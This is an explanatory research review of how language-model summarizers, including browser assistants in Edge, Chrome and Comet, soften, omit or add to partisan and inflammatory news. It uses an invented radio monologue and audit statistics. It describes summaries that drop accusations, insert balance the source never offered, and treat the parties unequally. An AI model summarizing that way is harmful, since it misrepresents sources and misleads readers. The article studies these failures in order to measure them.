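# How language models distort partisan and inflammatory media when they summarize it

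## How a language model summarizes an opinionated text, and what faithfulness means

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to produce a shorter version of a text that keeps its main content. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now let anyone paste in a newspaper column, a talk-show transcript or a campaign speech and get back a paragraph. Much of that material is partisan, and some of it is inflammatory. The summaries tend to be calmer than the source (the article, speech or broadcast that the model summarizes). Some also omit the source's main accusations or add an opposing view that the author never offered. Researchers disagree about which of these changes count as errors, so definitions matter more here than for summaries of uncontroversial texts such as weather reports.

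Far more Americans see AI summaries in search results than get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes as of August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. In the same survey, 77% saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). Somewhat fewer seem to read these summaries. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they do, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

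Other countries show a similar pattern. In a nine-country survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated search answers in the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of a news story. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers more markets, reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Of those users, 34% ask for summaries, which is the most common use in Canada and the UK. Chatbot use for news is above average among people who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), probably because they follow the news more closely in general.

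### An invented example

The passage below is an invention. No such host, mayor or bus lane exists. A radio host is attacking a mayor's plan for bus lanes:

> Let me tell you about the mayor and her precious bus lanes. She looked the shopkeepers on Mill Street in the eye and she lied to them. Those people have lost a third of their trade. A third! And the bill for this plan is forty million dollars, your money. Who got the contract? Her donor. What a coincidence. Now, do the buses run faster? Sure they do, I'll give her that. So does a getaway car. Folks, you don't write a polite letter to somebody who treats you like this. You recall her. Sign the petition, get to the polls and throw her out.

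The monologue makes six claims. The labels follow their weight in the host's argument, which differs from the order in which he makes them.

| Label | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The mayor lied to shopkeepers | Accusation |
| C2 | Voters should recall her (remove her by a vote before her term ends) | Call to action, neither true nor false |
| C3 | Her donor got the contract | Checkable fact, with a hint of corruption |
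| C4 | Shops lost a third of their trade | Checkable figure |
| C5 | The plan costs $40 million | Checkable figure |
| C6 | Buses do run faster | Concession |

A faithful summary in two sentences might read:

> A radio host accuses the mayor of lying to shopkeepers, suggests it is no coincidence that her donor got the bus-lane contract, and urges voters to recall her. He says shops have lost a third of their trade and the plan costs $40 million, but concedes that the buses run faster.

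### Selecting, rephrasing and merging

Older programs mostly summarized by extraction. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) describes an extractive program as a classifier that predicts which sentences of the source belong in the summary and copies them word for word. An abstractive summary contains words and phrases that do not occur in the source. *FEQA* (2020), which proposes testing summaries with questions, describes degrees of abstraction that range from lightly editing one sentence to condensing several sentences into new words.

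Extraction is appealing for contested material because a program that only copies text cannot invent words the speaker never said. But it can still mislead. "Sure they do, I'll give her that" is an exact quotation from the monologue, but it would be a terrible summary of it. Spoken rhetoric is also hard to understand when copied out of context. For example, "Her donor" is meaningless without the question before it.

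Language models usually write abstractive summaries. The model receives the source and the instruction as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates the summary one token at a time, computing how probable every possible next token is given the source, the instruction and the summary so far. It doesn't need a separate step to list the claims and pick the important ones. The terms selecting, rephrasing and merging describe differences a reader can find between the summary and the source, and one sentence of a summary often involves all three.

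Selection is the least visible of them. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined it by having 13 models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that the least important material drops out first. The researchers wrote questions that documents of each genre usually answer, such as who took part in a study. They split each document's answer to a question into single claims and measured what fraction of those claims each summary supported. If an answer contains four claims and the 50-word summary supports three, that question scores 0.75 at that length.

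The models were consistent, with repeated runs of the same model agreeing at roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from the same family did not reliably agree with each other more than with models from other families. The models' rankings matched the importance ratings of 18 human experts only weakly. The documents were medical abstracts, parts of research papers and meeting transcripts, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding only gives reason to suspect the same of talk radio summaries. If it carries over, different products would tend to drop the same accusations, and a reader who compared their summaries would not notice the omissions.

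Language models rephrase less than people do. On scientific abstracts, *Not too long do read* (2025) found that human writers used more of their own wording than any of the language models it tested. So when a model does reword a partisan source, the change is worth examining. If "lied" becomes "was less than candid", the model has replaced a short, common word that it could have copied.

Rewording also carries a risk of factual errors, which became more common in *FEQA*'s tests as sentences moved further from the source's wording. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) then examined whether methods that seemed to reduce such errors had merely made systems copy more. It compared systems at the same degree of copying and found no consistent improvement from the methods. Those systems are several generations old, but a summarizer can still look more faithful just by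 sticking closer to the source's words.

When a language model merges two accurate sentences, the grammar of the new sentence can obscure who made a claim. For example, a summary might say "The host says the mayor lied to shopkeepers" and "The host says her donor got the contract." The most natural way to join these is "The host says the mayor, whose donor got the contract, lied to shopkeepers." The new sentence still attributes the accusation of lying to the host, but it now seems to present the donor's contract as fact, even though almost all of its words come from the original two sentences.

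### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if it matches what the source says, whether or not the source is true, and factual if what it says is true. Partisan sources are wrong fairly often, and a summary that repeats their errors is faithful but not factual.

Suppose a host says the Mill Street shops lost a third of their trade, but tax records show they lost a tenth. The summary "The host says shops lost a third of their trade" is both faithful and factual, because he did say it. "Shops lost a third of their trade" matches the content of the source but is false, and it doesn't tell the reader who made the claim. "Shops lost a tenth of their trade" is true but unfaithful. "The host says shops lost a tenth of their trade" is unfaithful and false, because it misreports what he said, even though the figure is correct. The first summary differs from the second only in attribution,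 which means saying who made a claim so that it can be reported without being endorsed.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied summaries of BBC news articles. They call any part of a summary that the source does not support a hallucination, and they distinguish two kinds by origin. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one system described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor, though the article named him as a likely candidate for mayor of London. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the source, such as the year "2016", which the article never gave. Paraphrase does not count as an error, and neither does anything a reader could infer from the source.

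That "2016" was correct, which raises the question of whether a summary may add true facts that are missing from its source. Three trained annotators checked summaries of 500 articles by four systems and found unsupported material in more than 70% of each system's summaries. Those rates are out of date, because the systems predate today's language models. But the annotators also checked the opening sentences that BBC journalists had written for the same articles, and 77% of those also contained unsupported material, mostly because the journalists had put facts in the opening that the rest of the article did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on true additions. They favor allowing those that improve the summary, and give the example of a sports report that draws on knowledge of the game.

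This tolerance works much less well for the radio host. If the mayor does deny lying, and a summary of the host's monologue adds "The mayor denies lying," a reader will naturally assume that he mentioned her denial and will think him fairer than he was. For contested material, it is safer to follow the stricter rule and treat even a true addition as unfaithful unless the summary marks it as coming from elsewhere.

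### Why opinion is harder than plain news

Stance is the attitude, for or against, that a text expresses toward a person, party or policy. A report on a council vote is meant to convey the result, ideally without the reporter's stance. In the monologue, the host's stance is most of the message, and without it only a short item about a transport budget would remain.

In *P3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue that a faithful summary has to preserve the author's perspective as well as the facts. To test whether summaries do this, they ran 500 news articles through six systems, including two versions of GPT-3.5. A classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories, then labeled each article and summary as left, center or right. The label changed in more than half of the cases. Two standard collections of news articles come with reference summaries, which developers use to train and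 grade summarizers. The label changed in 57% to 61% of those too, so shifts of stance evidently predate chatbots. Some of the measured change may be noise, since a summary gives the classifier much less text than a full article does.

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, audit the summary features built into three web browsers, measuring accuracy and attitude separately. For accuracy, they label each sentence of a summary as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or unverifiable against it. In a summary of the bus-lane monologue, "the plan costs $40 million" would be supported, "buses are no faster" would be contradicted, and "the mayor denies lying" would be unverifiable. For attitude, they rate ideological bias, the slant that a text conveys through framing, tone and evaluative language, on a five-point scale from far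 left to far right. They also rate stance toward each US party as negative, neutral or positive.

Under this scheme, a summary can be perfectly accurate even if it removes all of the source's inflammatory tone. Xia and colleagues see possible benefits in removing it, since partisan news increases hostility and drives some people away from news altogether. They also accept the objection that framing and tone convey how urgent an event is and what it means politically, and may make a journalist's bias easier to spot.

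Distinguishing between reporting a stance and sharing it resolves much of this disagreement. A summary can show that its source was angry without using angry language itself. The two-sentence summary above does this with "accuses" and "urges", which also make clear which side the host is on. This makes measurement harder, because a classifier that scores only the leaning of the summary's own wording might label that summary neutral and wrongly record that the stance was lost.

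A summary can quote a claim, report it or endorse it. Quoting reproduces the source's language (the host said that the mayor "lied to them"). Reporting puts the claim in other words but still attributes it to the source (the host accuses the mayor of lying). Endorsing states the claim as fact (the mayor lied). It is easy to confuse these by accident, because verbs of speech can imply a judgment about the claim. Writing that the host "points out" that a donor got the contract accepts the claim, while "alleges" marks it as unproven and "says" does neither. If the source is a news story about the broadcast, the summary has to attribute each claim correctly to the reporter, the host or the mayor.

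### Three families of error

Softening weakens the source's stance, slant or emotion, as when a summary says the host "raises concerns about the mayor's communication with local businesses." Omission leaves out a claim or speaker important to the source, as when a summary covers the lost trade, the cost and the faster buses (C4 to C6) but not the lie, the recall or the donor (C1 to C3). Addition inserts something the source does not contain. In partisan material, this is typically invented balance in the form of opposing views, hedges or even-handed framing, such as "supporters argue that the lanes will cut pollution."

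Precision is the share of a summary's statements that the source supports, and coverage is the share of the source's important claims that the summary keeps. A summary limited to C4, C5 and C6 would score perfectly on precision, and only a check of coverage would expose the problem. A single sentence can also combine errors from different families. "The host weighs the cost of the bus lanes to local shops against the benefit of faster service" softens an attack into a discussion, drops the three claims he cares about most, and presents him as even-handed when he was not.

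## Softening of tone, stance and emotion

The largest test of softening is the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, which compared 13,777 political articles with 41,331 summaries of them. Most slanted articles kept their slant in the summary, while most angry articles had calmer summaries. On every measure of slant and emotion, the summaries weakened the tone more often than they strengthened it.

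### How the audit worked

The researchers chose 15 US news outlets: five on the left, such as MSNBC and the New York Times, five in the center, such as Reuters, and five on the right, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal. From each outlet they sampled 1,000 articles with political headlines, published between January 2024 and June 2025. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity Comet, asked each browser's built-in assistant for a summary and saved the answer. Each summary began in a new conversation so that earlier articles could not influence it.

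The final set contains the 13,777 articles that all three browsers could summarize, excluding very short articles and pages with only video or audio. The researchers used each browser's default summary feature and wrote no prompts, so the results reflect what ordinary readers got at the time, though the companies can change these features without notice.

To measure tone, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate the ideological slant of each article and each summary separately, along with its stance toward each party. The model also rated anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. A smaller classifier labeled each text as negative or not, where negativity included insults, sarcasm and scornful rhetorical questions as well as gloomy emotions. Another classifier, trained on 1,450 hand-labeled articles, rated personal tone, meaning how much a text relies on opinions and individual stories.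 A summary counted as softened if its rating was closer to neutral than its article's rating.

Human annotators checked these labels on only 25 articles and their 75 summaries. The automatic labels matched a human's 80% of the time for slant, 85% for negativity, 80% for anger, 74% for fear and 90% for personal tone. Two humans agreed with each other on 79% of slant labels, 88% of anger labels and 83% of fear labels. So GPT-5.2 was about as good as a second person at judging slant, but somewhat worse at judging anger and fear. With only 100 texts, a measured accuracy of 80% could reflect a true accuracy from about 71% to 87%. The audit also combines articles and summaries in its accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether the labelers read short texts differently from long ones.

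### How much tone the summaries lost

In the table below, "softened" is the share of articles with a trait where the summary weakened it, and "introduced" is the share of articles without the trait where the summary added it. Both are averages over the three browsers. The other columns show how common each trait was in the articles and in each browser's summaries.

| Trait | Softened | Introduced | Articles with trait | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
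|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 2.6% | 39% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% | 49% | 35% | 35% | 38% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% | 60% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% | 78% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Personal tone | 72.7% | 1.7% | 22% | 13% | 9% | 9% |

The 2.6% for slant is too low for this comparison, because it appears to average leftward and rightward shifts. Xia and colleagues also report that 94.7% of neutral articles got neutral summaries, so the other 5.3% must have gained a slant to the left or right. Softening was still almost six times as common as gaining a slant.

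The columns on the right help separate real softening from labeling errors. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labels a calm article as angry and then correctly labels its summary as calm, the audit records softening that never happened. But random errors also create false cases of added anger, and if they are equally common in articles and summaries, they leave the overall share of angry texts unchanged. That share fell from 60% to between 20% and 41%, far too much for random error to explain. Strong anger fell from 5.7% of articles to 0.3% of summaries in Edge, 0.9% in Chrome and 1.8% in Comet.

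By the same test, Comet hardly reduced slant overall. It summarized about a fifth of slanted articles more neutrally, but it also added a slant when summarizing some neutral articles, so the slanted share fell only from 39% to 37%. The claim that AI browsers reduce political slant applies mainly to Edge and Chrome.

No browser's summaries were the most neutral on every measure. Edge softened 73% of angry articles, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet, but it was the least likely to remove a personal tone (64%, compared with 74% for Chrome and 76% for Comet). The summaries weakened the stance toward a political party in about a third of cases, though not equally for both parties.

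Some of the apparent loss of slant may occur just because the summaries correctly attribute opinions to their sources. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that an author quotes or describes, so a summary that reports a columnist's attack without endorsing it should count as neutral. The instructions for anger had no such exception, so the fall in anger is harder to explain this way.

The summaries changed fear differently from anger. Chrome softened the fear in 20% of fearful articles and introduced fear into 15% of those without any, and for Comet the figures were 17% and 14%. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that had no fear in the original but some in all three summaries. Fear usually appeared because the summary, in condensing the article, stated a threat or criticism directly and dropped the hedges and context around it. One article began by reporting that a fire was under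 control and then described how it started. The summaries put the outbreak first, which made the same facts more alarming.

An earlier study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found much less overall softening. It had four models summarize 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the sentiment of each interview and summary. Between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries turned a negative interview neutral, while 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral one negative. The equivalent figures in the browser audit work out at about 17% and 4.5%. The difference could come from the material, the instructions or the models, since the four in the earlier study were small or already old at the time (GPT-3.5 was one of them).

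### One accusation at three strengths

Ratings of whole texts don't show which words changed. The three sentences below all report the same accusation from the bus-lane monologue (C1).

| Strength | Summary sentence |
|---|---|
| Full | The host accuses the mayor of lying to Mill Street shopkeepers. |
| Reduced | The host says that the mayor misled the Mill Street shopkeepers. |
| Faint | The host questions the mayor's openness with the Mill Street shopkeepers. |

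The second sentence no longer makes clear that the mayor knew she was saying something false, because people can mislead others by accident. The third drops the charge of dishonesty and suggests that the host wanted more consultation. A reader who saw only that sentence would not know why he wants voters to throw her out.

An accuracy check would probably pass all three sentences, because anyone who accuses the mayor of lying also believes she misled people and doubts her openness. Lack of space doesn't explain the difference, since each has eleven words.

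### Loss of morally charged words

Saying that a mayor "lied" both describes what the mayor did and condemns it. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, tested whether summaries keep such words. They argue that journalists use or quote morally charged language on purpose, so a summary that replaces it with neutral terms changes what the article conveys. In one of their examples, a news story quotes several NGOs condemning a US climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but readers would not learn how strong the condemnation was.

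The study used a collection of 400 news articles in which human annotators had marked each event as morally charged or neutral. About 21% of the 45,000 events were charged. The researchers set aside 60 articles as a test set and had three language models summarize them in up to 200 words, with five different instructions:

- The plain instruction simply asked for a summary.
- The direct instruction asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing.
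- The self-made list had the model first list the charged words and then try to keep them.
- The classifier's list came from a program that had learned from the human annotations.
- The annotators' list gave the model the words that humans had marked in that very article, which would be impractical in normal use.

The researchers counted how many charged words survived in each summary. Then they asked people to judge the summaries written by Llama-3-70B, the model that did best on standard quality measures. Crowd workers highlighted the passages in each article that they considered morally framed and rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. Eight experts in media and communication rated the summaries of 24 articles on a similar scale.

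| Instruction | Charged words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating | Quotations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 1.2 |
| Direct | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 1.3 |
| Self-made list | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 4.0 |
| Classifier's list | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 3.4 |
| Annotators' list | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 3.3 |

The classifier's list did best with both groups of judges. The gain over a plain summary was only a quarter of a point for the crowd workers but more than a full point for the experts. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed.

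Much of the loss comes from dropping quotations. The articles averaged 4.3 quotations, and the plain summaries only 1.2. Quotations made up 9% of the articles' text but 16% of the charged words, so paraphrasing them will tone down the text even if nobody intended it to.

Asking for strong language can also lead a model to add moral language to neutral passages. When the experts explained their ratings, this problem accounted for 14% of their remarks about the direct instruction and 23% of those about the list the model made itself. For plain summaries and the classifier's list, the figure was below 3%. The models were poor at finding charged words, and their lists matched the annotators' far less well than the classifier's did.

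Counting charged words isn't enough to measure how much a summary softens tone, stance or emotion. Liscio and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of charged words a summary kept and the crowd's rating of it. A summary of the monologue could keep the word "lied" but lose the accusation, by using the word in a sentence about whether politicians in general lie. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025 and the articles are mostly about the US, so the exact numbers are less useful than the differences between instructions.

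### Shortening, the labeler and the missing human baseline

A short text has less room for anger than a long one. One furious quotation may be enough for GPT-5.2 to label a long article as moderately angry, and almost any summary, by a person or a machine, might leave that quotation out. If so, the effect that the audit attributed to AI would be an effect of shortening.

Xia and colleagues partly tested whether shortening explains the softening by estimating how an article's length affected the chance that a summary softened it, controlling for topic, outlet and browser. Longer articles have to lose more to fit into a summary. For an article one standard deviation longer than average (on a logarithmic scale), the odds of softening were about 61% higher for anger, 45% higher for fear and 89% higher for personal tone. The effect on stance toward the parties was smaller but in the same direction.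 Length had no detectable effect on the softening of ideological slant or negativity. Shortening therefore probably explains part of the lost anger, but the lost slant needs another explanation. The estimates didn't control for summary length, so Edge might remove more anger than Comet partly because its summaries are shorter.

Other experiments show that short summaries can still have plenty of slant. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarize 1,000 news articles in about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the results. When the instruction asked for a left-wing perspective, Gemini labeled 95% of Grok 4's summaries and 89% of GPT-5's as left. When it asked for a right-wing perspective, Gemini labeled 83% and 61% as right. The study of moral language also supports this, since its best practical method kept 50%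 more charged words than the plain instruction did under the same 200-word limit.

The audit used the same labeler to score the articles and the summaries. This avoids differences between labelers, but it only works if the labeler treats long and short texts alike. Kennedy and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. When they asked their nine models to label 12,000 full articles as left, center or right, even the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the existing labels only 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the models chose "center" too often. A labeler that does this equally for articles and summaries will miss slant in both, and the comparison will still be reasonably fair. But if it does this more for short texts, summaries will seem softer than the articles even when they aren't. The audit's small validation sample can't show which is the case.

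The study of news summaries by Liu and colleagues shows how unreliable an older classifier can be. One of its collections pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by journalists. In 38% of these pairs, the classifier labelled the article left and the summary right. BBC journalists are unlikely to have reversed the politics of more than a third of their own stories, so the classifier was probably misreading very short texts.

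Those one-sentence summaries are also the closest thing to a human baseline for political slant. Their slant labels changed about as often as those of the models' summaries, but that count includes changes toward the extremes, so it doesn't measure whether people soften slant. The browser audit had no human-written summaries.

Film reviews allow a cleaner comparison, though on a less heated subject. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) measured how well the sentiment of a summary of several reviews tracked the film's Tomatometer score, the share of critics who liked it. Human-written summaries did considerably better than those by most models, with GPT-4 as the exception. So people can preserve an overall verdict at summary length, and by 2023 at least one model could too. However, the test measured how well the summaries ranked the films, so a model that halved the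 enthusiasm and scorn in every summary would still score high.

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same small models. The first learned to summarize from examples, and the second was trained further to produce summaries that people prefer. The sentiment scores of the second version's summaries varied 30–40% less, and three human judges also found them more neutral. Since both versions did the same task, shortening alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The further training included a penalty for straying from the first version. A larger penalty should have preserved more of that version's emotional range, but puzzlingly, it narrowed the range further. The exact percentage deserves little weight until someone explains or replicates this result.

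Models can make a text more emotional when they revise it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and machine revisions of argumentative essays by counting words associated with each emotion. Human edits typically changed any emotion by less than 5%, while general revisions by models raised positive language by 37–54% and negative language by 24–38%. An older comparison of whole news articles, *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023), found more fear and disgust in human writing but about equal amounts of anger. These results suggest that the loss of anger in the browser audit has more to do with summarizing than with a general tendency toward calm prose.

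*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) found that emotional intensity fell when texts passed through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3 Flash, each with the instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The drop was largest for morally charged negative emotions. The paper contrasts this with earlier research on people, which found that emotional content spreads more easily than other content. That research doesn't provide a human baseline either, because choosing to pass on an angry story is different from keeping its anger while summarizing it. A direct test would have journalists summarize the same articles as the browsers, at the same length, and have people rate the summaries without knowing which are which.

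## Whether left and right are softened equally

In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, Microsoft Edge softened right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet softened both about equally. All three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Neither result proves that the models have a political bias, because left-leaning and right-leaning articles also differ in ways other than politics. Experiments that change only a name in the text avoid this problem, but their results are less clear.

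### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

Suppose a model summarizes the bus-lane monologue twice, once with the mayor as a Democrat and once as a Republican, with nothing else changed. If the model writes in one summary that the host "questions the mayor's openness" and in the other that he accuses her of lying, it has treated matched texts unequally. A single pair could differ by chance, since a model's wording varies from run to run, but the same difference across hundreds of pairs would be hard to explain without the party label.

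Suppose a model summarizes a thousand left-leaning articles and a thousand right-leaning ones, and softens more of the right-leaning ones. The cause may not be political. The right-leaning articles might include more opinion columns, and a model that softened all columns alike would still produce the gap. Whatever the cause, the gap matters to someone who searches an archive of summaries, because one side will look milder than it was. But only matched texts can show whether an article's politics affect how the model summarizes it.

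The browser audit measured outcomes, controlling for each article's topic, length and outlet leaning, but not for whether the article was a column or a news report.

### Party and ideology in the browser audit

On average, the browsers softened 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones. Edge accounts for the whole gap. It softened 34% of left-leaning articles and 53% of right-leaning ones, while Chrome (30% and 28%) and Comet (21% and 19%) softened left-leaning articles slightly more often.

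In the ratings of stance toward each party, however, the browsers softened 41.2% of articles favorable to Republicans and 22.6% of those critical of them. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. The Republican gap appeared in every browser: 53% versus 24% in Edge, 40% versus 24% in Chrome, and 31% versus 20% in Comet.

Labeling errors probably exaggerate that gap. Only 835 articles were favorable to Republicans, while 4,203 were critical and 8,739 neutral. If GPT-5.2 mistook 2% of the neutral articles for favorable ones and another 2% for critical ones, each group would gain about 175 articles, which is a fifth of the favorable group but only 4% of the critical group. Most of these would be wrongly counted as softened. Errors on this scale are plausible, since GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 82% of the labels for stance toward Republicans (and 92% for Democrats).

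As with anger, a fairer comparison is how many texts had each trait before and after summarizing. The last three columns of the table below show the change in that number, calculated from the audit's label counts.

| Trait | Articles with trait | Softened (average) | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 28.3% | −25% | −21% | −9% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 33.3% | −48% | −14% | 0% |
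| Favorable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | −16% | −17% | −5% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | −33% | −25% | −22% |
| Favorable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | −44% | −22% | −14% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | −20% | −19% | −15% |

By this measure, Chrome and Comet reduced praise and criticism of Republicans by similar amounts, and only Edge still has a large gap between the two. But in all three browsers, criticism of Democrats still fell more than criticism of Republicans, and praise of Republicans fell more than praise of Democrats. Both differences favor Democrats. The ideology ratings show the opposite tilt for Chrome and Comet, where the number of left-leaning texts fell more than the number of right-leaning ones.

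The direction also varies by topic. On immigration, the browsers softened 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they softened 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Neutral articles about gender and diversity became left-leaning in 14% of summaries and right-leaning in 3%. Xia and colleagues note that summaries often shifted toward the party that voters associate with the issue, though immigration, traditionally a Republican issue, is an exception. An overall average therefore depends partly on which topics were in the news, and a sample with more immigration stories would show more softening of right-leaning articles relative to left-leaning ones.

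*What Stays and What Goes* (2026), a smaller study of chatbots by Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi, also compared news from liberal and conservative outlets. According to Xia and colleagues, it found that summaries reduced ideological slant and differed depending on which side the news came from. The study used its own prompts, so the differences aren't limited to the browsers' default summary features. It too compared results across different articles.

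### Why praise of Republicans might be easier to remove

To explain the party gap, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries and concluded that praise is easier to remove than criticism. Articles often praise a politician through positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotations, which a summary can easily lose. Criticism is more often the substance of the article. A flattering profile of the bus-lane mayor could shrink to a neutral list of her projects, but a summary of the host's monologue has to mention what he accuses her of because the monologue contains little else.

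They also noticed that articles critical of Republicans tended to focus on that criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans. Summaries tend to drop side themes. Of the articles critical of Democrats, 27% were also favorable to Republicans, while 14% of those critical of Republicans were also favorable to Democrats.

This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. If praise were generally easier to remove, the browsers would have softened praise of Democrats more than criticism of them, but they didn't. The side themes could account for the difference, but too few articles carry both labels for that overlap to explain it alone. If the chance of softening criticism depended only on whether the article also praised the other party, the browsers would have had to soften the criticism in about 93% of the mixed articles and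 only 11% of the rest to produce the audit's figures. Criticism can also be a side theme in articles that praise nobody, so the explanation may still be partly right, but 20 articles are too few to settle it.

The ease of removing praise also doesn't explain Edge's results, because all three browsers summarized the same articles, and any praise that was easy for Edge to remove was equally easy for Chrome and Comet. Xia and colleagues compared 15 sets of summaries and found some in which Edge described an article's argument as a discussion. Comet reported that one article "argues that blaming Trump" for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses whether Trump is responsible" and then gave a milder version of the argument.

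Edge usually introduced its answer as a clear, concise summary, but in 3.5% of cases it replaced "concise" with "neutral". It did so in 6.6% of summaries of articles favorable to Republicans, compared with 1.9% for articles favorable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that Edge may be biased toward softening pro-Republican content. However, the summaries introduced as neutral could cover at most an eighth of the pro-Republican articles that Edge softened, so the word can't account for much of the effect.

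Edge might also be responding to angry language rather than party. It removed more anger than the other browsers did, so if right-leaning articles more often express their slant through angry language, Edge would soften more of them regardless of their politics. Swapping the parties in the same articles and running both versions through Edge would distinguish these explanations.

### Changing only the outlet's name

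A browser's assistant usually has access to the name of the outlet that published a page. In the audit, 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets got right-leaning summaries and only 1% got left-leaning ones. For left-leaning outlets, 6% of neutral articles got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones. Either the outlet's name influenced the summary, or the articles already had a faint slant that GPT-5.2 did not detect.

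Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of an outlet's name alone. They gave models the same articles without a name and under the names of nine outlets, three each from the left, center and right. In one experiment, six models labeled each article as left, center or right. The labels tended to shift toward the politics of the named outlet, so attributing an article to Breitbart tended to move its label to the right.

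Invented outlet names had a similar effect. Names such as "Patriot's Chronicle" moved the labels from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to the right by an average of 0.36 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), while names such as "Progressive Voice" moved them to the left by only 0.04. The models evidently responded to the political associations of the words, since the outlets don't exist. The effect generally grew with model size in the Qwen and Llama families, and it was stronger in models that had been further trained to follow instructions.

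The effect on summaries was much less clear. Five models summarized 450 articles in three, five or ten sentences, and a classifier rated the sentiment toward the people and organizations in each summary. Adding an outlet's name had the largest effect on Mistral Small, changing the share of people and organizations with negative sentiment in its five-sentence summaries by an average of 16 percentage points. But the change was almost the same for left, center and right outlets. These averages count increases and decreases alike, so they don't show a political direction. Some of the change may also be ordinary variation, because the models' settings allowed some randomness in word choice.

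A second classifier rated the leaning of summaries from 0 (left) to 2 (right):

| Model | Left outlet named | Center outlet named | Right outlet named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Small | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote summaries that were slightly further left under a right-wing name than under a left-wing one. Only Gemma 2's scores rise steadily from left to right, by 0.07 in total. All 15 averages are multiples of one-ninetieth before rounding, which suggests each comes from about 90 summaries. If so, Gemma's change is equivalent to six summaries moving one step to the right.

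Park and Kim also asked five people to judge summaries of ten articles. Four of the five people saw a difference in political stance between the versions more often than not, but the difference did not always match the named outlet's leaning. For one article, three of the five judged the summary with the right-wing outlet's name to be left-leaning.

Individual examples show what an effect could look like. When an article about a speech by Barack Obama was labeled as coming from HuffPost, Gemma 2 wrote in its summary that he "cast Trump as a threat". With the BBC label, the summary used "painted" instead of "cast", and with the Breitbart label it left the statement out. For a reader, that omission would matter more than any of the average differences in the table. But the averages change so little that examples like this can't establish that outlet names push summaries in a consistent direction.

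### Combining left, center and right sources

Search engines and news apps often summarize several articles about the same event at once. These summaries can also favor a side by taking more from some sources than from others.

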